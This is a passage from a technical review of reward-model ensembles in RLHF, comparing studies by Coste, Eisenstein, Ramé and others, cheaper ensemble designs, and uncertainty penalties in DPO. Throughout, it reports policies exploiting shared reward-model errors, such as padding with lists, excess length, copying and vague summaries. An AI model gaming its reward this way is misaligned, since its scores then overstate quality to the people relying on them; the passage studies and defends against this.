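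The two defences work well together because the KL penalty penalises every change in the policy, good or bad, while the variance rule penalises only responses on which the ensemble members disagree. With noisy labels, the plain mean needed a KL penalty of 0.1 to perform best, ten times the penalty that the cautious rules needed.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. They take this as a hint that the mean lets a policy exploit whichever member overrates a response. The rise under the mean supports that reading, but the small rise under the variance rule is weaker evidence, because a policy penalised for variance will reduce it whether or not its responses improve.

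The results held when they flipped 35% of the labels, and when they extended PPO to 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01. They did not test whether ensembles still help when people keep supplying new labels during training, as in the 2017 system.

The sample responses show a smaller improvement than the scores do. After PPO on a single reward model, the policy wrote long answers that repeated the same few sentences. The ensembles mostly prevented this repetition, but one answer from a policy trained with the variance rule still states five times that cloud computing gives quick access to data. Another answer places Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of Seattle, when it is about 14 miles south. The small policy had probably not learned where the airport is, and neither an ensemble nor the gold score could supply that fact.

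### Human labels and separately pretrained members

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human labels for two of their three tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy summarised news articles and the reward model checked whether each article supported its summary.

The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed more about a policy's responses as the policy was trained. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this while training a policy on Reddit summaries. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five responses to each prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was clearly lower between reward models from different pretraining runs.

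All ensembles had five members. The table shows how often the best-of-n response, chosen by the ensemble's mean score, beat a response from the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning-seed ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (n = 64), 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
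| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue (n = 32), 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

With the largest models, an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models cut the share of summaries that lost to the starting policy from 14.7% to 10%, while an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed cut it to 12.7%. A single larger reward model can work as well as an ensemble. One model with 3 billion parameters performed about as well as five separately pretrained models with 770 million each (85.3% against 85.0% on summaries, 77.9% against 79.2% on dialogue), and one with 770 million did better than five with 220 million each on both tasks.

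The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels, to compare responses chosen with the largest reward models. Ensembles again beat single models on both tasks. The extra benefit of separate pretraining was statistically clear on summaries but not on dialogue.

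Under PPO, the benefit depended heavily on the KL penalty. These are the larger T5 judge's scores for dialogue policies trained on the smallest reward models, again with the mean.

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning-seed ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

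At a penalty of 0.3, the policy stays so close to its starting point that the choice of reward model hardly matters. At 0.025, a single model produces a bad policy, while a pretraining-seed ensemble produces a fairly good one. A careful developer would tune the penalty for each method, though, so the fair comparison is between the best scores in each column, which are 1.43, 1.50 and 1.75. An ensemble therefore protects against a badly chosen penalty and also produces a somewhat better policy when the penalty is well tuned.

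Separate pretraining did not always improve an ensemble's score. On summaries with the largest reward models and a penalty of 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model. With the smallest reward models and the same penalty, the policy overoptimised even against the pretraining-seed ensemble, which was the most diverse. The scores on summaries were −1.78 for a single model, −1.31 for a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and −0.82 for a pretraining-seed ensemble, all far below what the same reward models achieved with a penalty of 0.03.

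Cautious rules did not generally improve on the mean. For the largest pretraining-seed ensembles on summaries, the best-of-n win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with the smallest models on summaries. This fits the result of Coste and colleagues if cautious rules help mainly when individual members are erratic, as small models trained on randomly flipped labels are likely to be.

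### Habits that whole ensembles reward

A policy can still be exploiting errors in its reward while its scores keep rising. Eisenstein and colleagues examined responses from policies trained on the 770-million-parameter models and found five patterns that were far more pronounced than anything in the preference data.

After training on the ensemble, the assistant answered in lists around 50% of the time, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and a measure of copying from the original post also doubled. News summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This is an easy way to score well on factual support, because a summary that makes few specific claims is hard to contradict. Ensembles brought only small gains on the news task, and the source of their diversity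 made little difference, probably because every member rewarded the same shortcut.

To see whether the members shared these habits, Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a policy on each member alone. All five policies for Reddit summaries drifted towards longer text, and all five for news drifted towards shorter text. If the members' errors had been unrelated, the policies would have drifted in different directions. The evidence for lists is less consistent, because only three of the five dialogue policies reached a share of about 50%. The other two members may have rewarded lists less. The ensemble in this test used the mean, which can easily favour lists when only three of the five members reward them strongly. Using the minimum might have reduced the use of lists, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

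The researchers picked out these habits by eye, and some may partly reflect what people want. For example, a list can be a good answer to a request for book recommendations. But the preference data contained few responses this extreme, so the labels provide little evidence that they deserve such high rewards.

### Why nobody can see a shared error in the scores

Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble give answers with lists 2 extra points. Those answers might really be 2 points better, or all five models might overrate them by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no method of combining them can show which is true. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that any amount common to all the members' scores can be counted as either quality or error. Finding the error therefore requires a judgement from outside the ensemble or a further assumption.

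They also show what happens when a policy searches for high scores. Let v be the variance of the error in the ensemble's average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the response that best-of-n selects, apart from any constant that applies to every response to the prompt, is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln n}$$

This formula can express an ensemble's benefit as extra search. If five members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces v to 0.84. The ensemble then reaches at n = 141 the same limit that a single reward model reaches at n = 64, so using five members only about doubles n. With a correlation of 0.2, v falls to 0.36, and the ensemble reaches that limit at n of about 100,000. In both cases, a policy can still exploit the members' shared error through more search.

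In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four automatic judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between the judges' errors. However, they measured those errors against another learned judge. They prove that random noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share, so the panel could be equivalent to more than 1.5 independent judges.

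### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differed in several ways at once.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Gold reward model, with 0% or 25% flipped | People, for dialogue and Reddit summaries |
| Source of diversity | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Judge | The gold model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model, PaLM 2, and inspection of the responses |
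| Length of PPO | 3,000 steps, or 10,000 in one test | 20,000 steps |
| When they measured the policy | Throughout training | At the end, for each KL penalty |

Diversity cannot explain the disagreement, because the study with the more pessimistic conclusion used ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, and these were more diverse than any that Coste and colleagues built.

The labels are a better explanation. Random flips don't teach a reward model to prefer a particular feature, such as length or lists. Members that train on the same flipped labels in a different order can memorise them differently, and the minimum and the variance rule are good at removing the errors that differ between members. Human labels contain random mistakes too, but they also contain consistent biases, which every member learns from the same data. Coste and colleagues' noisy condition therefore added the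 kind of label error that ensembles handle best. Their gains with clean labels show that ensembles don't depend on such noise, since limited data and random initial weights also cause errors that differ between members.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward model defines what is good. If it scores long answers slightly too highly and the ensemble learns this from its labels, the shared bias doesn't count as an error. The gold model did penalise the repetitive answers from single reward models, so it could detect some excess length, but it could only reveal errors that the smaller models had added to its own. Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same effect directly under PPO, where evaluations by PaLM 2 showed more overoptimisation than those by the T5 judge trained on the ensemble's own preference data.

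Longer training probably also contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with a learning rate five times as high. They also object that when KL divergence and reward are measured along a single run, the policy may not yet have fully exploited the reward available at each divergence. But the cautious ensembles stayed stable in Coste and colleagues' test with 10,000 steps, so a short run is not the whole explanation.

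Much of the conflict disappears if we apply the same definition to both studies. Coste and colleagues call overoptimisation solved when the gold score stops falling. By that standard, the pretraining-seed ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues also did well, because the T5 judge's scores fell only with the smallest reward models. The pessimistic verdict comes mainly from the second judge and from reading the responses. Coste and colleagues published only a few responses, and their policies quite possibly had habits like these too.

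### Do the members extrapolate alike?

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss such habits because the members may disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, yet make the same mistake about responses far from it. They do not test this explanation separately, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work.

Suppose preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and each of five ensemble members learned to add a fixed reward per standard deviation of extra length: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The table shows the scores for summaries that are longer than average by different amounts.

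| Extra length, in standard deviations | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 86 | 0 |

The members disagree more as the summaries grow, but all of them reward extra length. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation therefore keep rewarding it however long the summaries get. Only the variance rule eventually stops, because the variance grows with the square of the length. In this example the reward peaks at 50 standard deviations, long after the summaries have become useless. If the five weights were 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, it would peak at about 3. The variance rule can therefore limit exploitation of an error that all members share, if they differ enough in how strongly they reward it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested a penalty on the standard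 deviation, which could be another reason for the different results.

The growing disagreement during policy training can be consistent with ensemble members extrapolating alike. The rankings compared five responses that the same policy had written at the same stage of training. Once all five are long, the members can disagree about which is best and still agree that all of them are better than a short one.

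Existing results fit the explanation better for some habits than for others. The preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so every ensemble member could have learned these trends and extended them too far. The data did not favour lists in this way, so the members must have learned to score them highly for another reason, perhaps because of their pretraining text, which came from the same source, or because of some other quality that lists tend to have.

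Ensemble members also share errors on responses that no policy has optimised. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints RewardBench results from Yang and colleagues for 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 400,000 comparisons. Averaging three models raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 65.3% to 71.3%. It did not correct the models' consistent errors on a set of hard chat comparisons, in which the worse answer often looks attractive. A single model scored 38.0% on that set and the ensemble scored 37.5%, while guessing would score 50%.

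There is therefore good evidence that the members agree on bad responses, but distance from the training data is only one possible cause. Researchers could test this explanation by lengthening responses step by step, or rewriting them as lists, and comparing each member's scores with human judgements. If the members' errors grew together as responses moved further from the training data, the explanation would hold. If the errors were just as strongly correlated on familiar responses, the shared labels or pretraining would be the more likely cause.

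### Newer models and unfamiliar prompts

All these reward models were small even by 2023 standards, and more recent tests only partly fill the gap in evidence on larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that a three-member ensemble averaged 71.0% across all of RewardBench, against 68.2% for a single model. With 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble averaged 65.2% and the single model 64.2%, but the ensemble was 9.2 points more accurate on reasoning and 7.4 points less accurate on safety. An ensemble can therefore make a reward model less accurate in an important category even if its average improves.

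Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO and best-of-n on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. They left the three-member ensemble out of these runs but included a pair of reward models. One had learned from ordinary comparisons, and the other had learned from a much smaller dataset to predict ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. These two models should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their seed.

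With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the pair did better under PPO than two more elaborate single models, one of them GRM, and its gold score rose steadily. But it did worse under best-of-n than the ordinary reward model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker member. For example, if one model's error has a variance of 1, the other's has a variance of 4 and the errors are independent, their plain average has a variance of 1.25, worse than the better model alone. Weighting the better model four times as heavily would reduce the variance to 0.8. Diversity helps only if the members are about equally good or the weights account for the difference.

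In these tests, a single network that learned both tasks at once gave the best results, which suggests that different kinds of labels can be more useful than extra copies of a model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear overoptimisation on the unfamiliar prompts. Larger reward models may therefore need less protection, but best-of-n went only to n = 405, and a fixed amount of optimisation is an easier test for a stronger model.

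Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on school mathematics problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and each rule picked one solution per problem.

| Rule | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

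The results of the rules for combining scores differed by only one problem. Averaged over every possible choice of judges, the full panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its chosen solutions less. Only 3% of the policy's solutions were correct, so there were few correct ones to select. Afrin and Shihab say their results may not extend to frontier-sized models.

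These newer results agree better with Eisenstein and colleagues. Ensembles still help, but they don't remove errors that their members share, and averaging the members' scores is hard to beat. The results don't support the stronger claim that a cautious rule practically eliminates the problem. However, neither study repeats the 2023 PPO experiments with larger ensembles, so it is unclear how much an ensemble would add to a large, well-trained reward model. The 2023 results give no sign that the benefit vanishes with size. Ensembles' win rates over single models held up or improved across the model sizes Coste and colleagues tested, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that even their largest reward models still overrated the responses they scored highest.

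### Ensemble penalties in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no score for an ensemble to correct. An ensemble can still be used during training to identify responses with uncertain rewards. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) developed several ways to do this in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*.

DPO treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward. With π for the current policy and ρ for the starting policy, the implicit reward of a response and the loss on a comparison are

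$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}, \qquad L = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The simplest penalty subtracts the uncertainty u from each response's reward. Working through the same derivation as for ordinary DPO gives

$$L_{\text{add}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) + u(y^+) - u(y^-)\big)$$

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and an ordinary comparison has a weight of 0.50 in the policy update. If the preferred response has an uncertainty of 1 and the rejected one has none, the weight falls to 0.27. If only the rejected response has an uncertainty of 1, the weight rises to 0.73. If both do, the two terms cancel and the weight stays at 0.50, even though this is the least trustworthy of the three uncertain comparisons.

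To avoid the cancellation, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by e^(−u/τ) instead, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the loss, this multiplies each implicit reward by e^(u/τ). They tested both versions with GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Anthropic's dialogue data. The uncertainties came from five smaller GPT-2 reward models, each trained on 90% of the comparisons. The table gives average reward scores for the resulting responses, with both penalties at medium strength.

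| Responses | 500 test prompts | 50 prompts with the most uncertain rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Plain DPO | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| DPO with additive penalty | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| DPO with multiplicative penalty | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 0.31 | −0.35 |

The multiplicative penalty scored best, beating plain DPO by 0.10, which is several times the reported standard error. But the scores appear to come from the same ensemble that supplied the penalty, so they can't reveal errors that its members share. On the uncertain prompts, the ensemble even scored the starting policy above the responses that people had preferred, so its scores are doubtful where the penalty should matter most. The effect of penalty strength on these prompts was also inconsistent. Raising the additive penalty from 30% to 50% improved the score from −0.29 to −0.09, while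 the same change to the multiplicative penalty worsened it from −0.08 to −0.22.

The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Houliston and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to weaken updates on uncertain comparisons, but the multiplicative formula strengthens them at first. With a factor of 1.3 on both responses, the initial update strength is 0.65 instead of 0.50, and it stays above the ordinary strength until the margin between the implicit rewards reaches about 1.1. Plain DPO had barely improved on the starting policy, so faster learning could account for part of the gain. Multiplying also penalises uncertainty only when rewards are positive. It lowers a reward of 2 to 1 but raises a reward of −2 to −1, which makes an uncertain bad response look better.

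Afrin and Shihab tried another way to use disagreement in DPO, to help select the training comparisons. Their pilot used three training seeds and found no reliable evidence that this improved performance or that it made no difference.

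## Can an ensemble be made cheaper without losing its benefit?

An ensemble of K full reward models needs K times the memory of a single model and K times the compute, both to train and to score each response. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the time this takes with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. One reward model trained in about an hour and scored a batch of 32 responses in 0.38 seconds. Four reward models took about four hours to train and 1.54 seconds to score a batch on the same chip. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. At two bytes per weight, one 7-billion-parameter reward model takes up 14 GB and five take up 70 GB. During PPO, memory also has to hold the policy, a copy of the starting policy and a network that estimates future reward.

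The extra scoring slows training less than one might expect from these figures, because a reward model reads a finished response in a single pass, while the language model writes it one token at a time. If scoring with one reward model takes 5% of a training run, using four would lengthen the run by only 15%. Still, developers have tried several ways to get the benefit of an ensemble from something closer to one network.

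| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Networks in memory | Passes to score a response | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K full reward models | K | K | K | All the weights |
| K heads on one network | 1 | 1 | 1 | The final layer |
| K low-rank adapters | K | 1, plus small adapters | K | Small changes to many layers |
| Dropout left on | 1 | 1 | 1 to K | Which units are off |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | The final layer |
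| Averaged weights | K | 1 | 1 | Nothing, once merged |

### Several heads on one network

In a reward model, a final layer called the head turns the network's hidden state into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one network, trained the heads and network together, and used the lowest of the three scores. Each head has only about 2,000 weights in the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model they used, so extra heads add almost no memory or computation.

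The heads all take the same hidden state as input, so if the network represents a padded answer and a thorough one in the same way, no head can score them differently. The heads can also become too similar. If the network is frozen and the heads are fully trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, they end up identical wherever they start. Anchors, different data for each head or early stopping can prevent this.

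The rule for combining the scores therefore matters more than it does with full reward models. The mean of two linear heads is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 \cdot z + w_2 \cdot z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2) \cdot z$$

which is just another linear head, so averaging adds nothing that a single reward model could not express. The minimum can do more. Suppose one head adds 1 point per unit of extra length and another subtracts 0.5. Their mean still rewards length, but their minimum is highest at average length and falls in both directions.

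Ahmed and colleagues ran PPO on a set of instructions for 15 epochs, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model and three seeds per method. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model did better and reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a network, because each full model had trained for three epochs and the three-headed model for only one. It does show that using heads can cut training from nine epochs in total to one.

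A related design, BRME, first trains an ordinary reward model and then several heads in a second phase. According to *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), BRME uses the lowest score among the heads to balance the ordinary model's score during PPO.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA adapters let members differ throughout the network. Each member keeps the pretrained weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so member k uses

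$$W_k = W + B_k A_k$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An ensemble of five therefore needs one copy of the large network and five small adapters.

Adapters save a lot of memory but little scoring time. Each one changes the hidden states from the first layer it modifies onward, so every member needs its own pass through the network. *RewardUQ* tested adapter ensembles only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required, but tested methods that leave the network frozen up to 32 billion.

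Ensemble members with separate low-rank adapters still share everything learned in pretraining, and the low rank limits how far fine-tuning can separate them. But they can differ more than members that have only separate linear heads. Zhai and colleagues used adapters for reward-model ensembles in 2023, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared them with linear heads in 2024. According to Fu and Xue's summary of that comparison, the adapters were more effective against the exploitation of reward errors.

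### Dropout left on while scoring

Developers normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different random set of units and gives a slightly different score. The mean score over K passes then serves as the reward, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested on models trained with DPO, dropout applies only right before the last layer, so the earlier layers need to run only once for all K passes.

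The passes all use the same trained weights, so their spread measures something different from disagreement between separately trained models. For a linear head with a dropout probability of q, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 z_j^2$$

With a dropout rate of q = 0.1 and a score of 2, the standard deviation is 0.07 if a hundred features contribute 0.02 each, and 0.67 if one feature contributes the whole score. Dropout can therefore flag a response whose score depends on a single feature. But the formula doesn't include the number of labels, so a feature with a given weight adds the same variance whether ten comparisons support it or ten thousand.

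### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer does take the number of labels into account. The network supplies the hidden state z, and a single linear head θ gives the reward θ·z. The prior belief about θ is the one that corresponds to an L2 penalty of strength λ. After training, a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights approximates what the labels imply about θ. The uncertainty of a response's reward is then

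$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i \sigma'(m_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^{\top}$$

Here, I is the identity matrix, z⁺ and z⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and m is the reward margin between them. σ′(m) equals σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin grows. A comparison therefore reduces uncertainty most when the model gives the two responses similar rewards, and only along the direction in which their hidden states differ.

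*RewardUQ* leaves σ′ out of H, following earlier work, because H is then easy to update as labels arrive. This treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. The table applies both versions to the earlier one-feature example, with λ = 1.

| Agreeing comparisons | Fitted weight | Uncertainty with σ′ | Uncertainty without σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
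| 100 | 3.36 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant would correct their overall size, but not how quickly they shrink as labels accumulate.

A Bayesian last layer adds little computation. According to Hahami and colleagues, it needs one pass through the network plus a matrix product of about d² multiplications, where d is the size of the hidden state. With d = 4,096, that product takes about 17 million multiplications, while a 7-billion-parameter network needs roughly 7 billion per token. The reward distribution is also normal by construction, so the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance is exact. However, the formula assumes that the hidden state is correct. If fine-tuning has led the network to represent long answers as good ones, the layer can give them the wrong reward with low variance.

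### Averaging the weights

The methods so far save resources by making members share a network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead train several full reward models and merge them into one:

1. Each reward model starts from the same fine-tuned language model. Its final layer is trained first, with the rest of the network frozen, so that a random layer doesn't disturb the hidden states.
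2. The runs then diverge through different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. They can also start from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run.
3. The final weights are averaged, number by number, over the M models.

The merged model takes the same storage and compute to use as a single reward model. Training still takes M runs, although developers who try several learning rates will already have some of the models.

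Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch would usually fail. Suppose a small network computes accuracy minus length. In one copy, the first hidden unit measures accuracy and has an output weight of 1, and the second measures length and has an output weight of −1. In another copy, the two units are swapped. Both copies give identical scores. But if their weights are averaged, each hidden unit measures a mixture of accuracy and length, and each output weight is zero, so the score is always zero.

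Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network avoid this problem because their units keep roughly the same roles. Their weights also stay close together, and over a small distance a network's score changes almost linearly with its weights. The score from the averaged weights is then close to the average of the scores:

$$r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_{\phi_i}(x,y), \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

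Ramé and colleagues tested this on 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by language models whose outputs were not in the training data. Averaging the weights of two reward models gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their scores, about 76%. Both methods beat the individual models by less than one percentage point. Averaging several checkpoints from one reward-model run worked less well, because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the later ones were too similar.

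### Does averaging weights remove memorised errors?

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights suppresses memorised labels better than averaging scores does. They use a simplified two-layer network in which each run either learns a feature or misses it. If a share p of the runs learns a feature, averaging their scores multiplies the feature by p. Averaging their weights multiplies it by p² because the factor p applies both in the layer that detects the feature and in the layer that scores it.

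A feature that every run learns keeps its full coefficient whether the runs' scores or their weights are averaged. A feature that only one run in five learns has a coefficient of 0.2 when scores are averaged and 0.04 when weights are averaged. Runs tend to memorise wrong labels through different accidental features, so these shrink most. Averaging weights also shrinks useful features that only some runs learn. If only two runs in five learn to check facts, that feature's coefficient is 0.4 when scores are averaged and 0.16 when weights are averaged.

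For a network with L layers, the coefficient becomes p^L, which would remove almost everything the runs don't share. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal accuracies in the first test, so the argument seems more reliable for the direction of the difference than for its size.

To test it, Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and compared the two ways of merging a pair of reward models.

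| Comparisons | Agreement with the labels | Averaged weights compared with averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training, flipped labels | 45–49% | Lower, so less memorisation |
| Training, correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| New, similar to training | 77–78% | Similar or slightly higher |
| New, from other language models | 71–72% | Higher |

The pattern matches the argument, but the gain on new data is small. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy on the last kind of comparison from about 76% to about 71%, and averaging weights recovered less than a point of that loss. The merged model still reproduced more than 40% of the flipped labels. Coste and colleagues' score ensembles clearly beat single reward models when the same share of labels was flipped, so Ramé and colleagues go too far in stating that averaging scores fails to improve robustness to noisy labels.

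### Policies trained on averaged weights

The improvement was much larger when Ramé and colleagues used the reward models to select summaries or train a policy. A large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels and also judged the results. In best-of-n selection from up to 1,000 summaries, the summary chosen by a six-model average beat a randomly chosen one in up to 92.5% of comparisons. It also won more often than it lost against summaries chosen by single reward models, by a two-model score ensemble and by a two-model weight average.

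They then trained policies with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. After 3,500 steps on the six-model average, the policy won 99.8% of comparisons with the starting policy and 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

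These win rates probably overstate the advantage. The reward models were trained on PaLM-L's preferences and PaLM-L also judged the outputs, so the judging could not penalise biases the reward models had learned from it. The main runs also used the same KL penalty, 0.003, for every type of reward model, although Ramé and colleagues found that a single reward model needs a stronger penalty than an average does. A fairer test would compare each method at its best KL penalty.

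The comparison with score ensembles is less complete. To save compute, Ramé and colleagues ran only two-member score ensembles during policy training, so their six-model weight average had three times as many members. A two-model weight average still did better than the two-member score ensemble, which is the best evidence here for averaging weights rather than scores. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) also includes both methods as baselines, but with five models for the score ensembles and six for the weight average.

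### What merging gives up

A merged model returns a single score, so a developer can't take the minimum of the members' scores, subtract their variance or see which responses the members disagree about. Ramé and colleagues reply that the plain mean often works as well as more cautious rules, as Eisenstein and colleagues had found. That answers the objection for the training reward, but developers can also use disagreement for other purposes, for example to choose which responses to send to people. A developer could keep the original models on disk and occasionally run them on a sample of the policy's responses, while the merged model scores the rest.

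Merging also doesn't work for the most diverse ensembles. The separately pretrained members that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues don't share a starting network, so their weights can't sensibly be averaged. And merging preserves any bias that all the members share. Ramé and colleagues point out that if every reward model relies on length, the average probably will too.

### Merging experts inside one network

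UMM-RM produces its members in a single training run by using a mixture of experts, a network in which parallel copies of some layers handle different inputs. Fu and Xue made eight experts by copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One shared expert is always active with a weight of 0.75, and for each token a router divides the remaining 0.25 among two, four or six of the other seven.

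After training on comparisons, the experts were merged into one ordinary layer. The shared expert kept its weight of 0.75, and a short second stage of training on 1,000 training comparisons set the weights of the others. The finished reward model is the same size as a single one and takes the same time to score.

| Reward model | Training time | Time per batch | Relative scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
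| Single | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds | 1.00 |
| Mixture of experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 0.91 seconds | 2.39 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds | 4.04 |
| UMM-RM | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds | 1.00 |

Under PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the gold score collapsed with a single reward model. With UMM-RM, the score also fell after its peak but ended well above the single model's. The UMM-RM versions trained with four or six active experts generally scored higher than the four-member ensembles and a weight average of three models. However, the gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as these reward models, so it could miss errors they all share.

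GPT-4.1 nano then compared responses from the final policies. The table shows the results for UMM-RM with six active experts.

| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Policy trained on a single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy trained on the ensemble mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Policy trained on the ensemble minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
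| Policy trained on the ensemble's variance rule | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

UMM-RM's lead over the ensemble mean is small, and with four active experts it lost to the ensemble mean by 17.1% to 11.8%. Matching an ensemble in a quarter of the scoring time would still be useful.

The accuracy results raise doubts about the baselines. On comparisons of harmless answers, the single reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B matched only 38.6% of the labels. With 500 test comparisons, that is about five standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing, so something had gone wrong with its training or the data. UMM-RM scored between 48.8% and 50.8% on the same test. Fu and Xue count this as an improvement of at least ten points, but it only raises accuracy to about chance.

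It is also unclear whether merging is what protects the policy. With six active experts, the unmerged network's gold score generally kept rising during PPO, while the merged network's score peaked higher and then declined. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. At a weight of 0.1 the policy exploited the reward model, at 0.5 the final gold score was the highest of the four settings tested, and at 0.9 it was the lowest.

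### Would one larger reward model do as well?

None of these experiments compares an ensemble, a lighter substitute for one and a larger single model at the same computing budget. The closest is by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model roughly matched an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models. The single model had about 22% fewer parameters to store and run than the five together and needed one pretraining run instead of five.

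Ramé and colleagues' results also suggest this. The larger reward model they used to check for overoptimisation reached 80.1% on the unfamiliar summaries, about four points above the weight averages of two smaller models. It was also pretrained separately, so size may not explain the whole gap.

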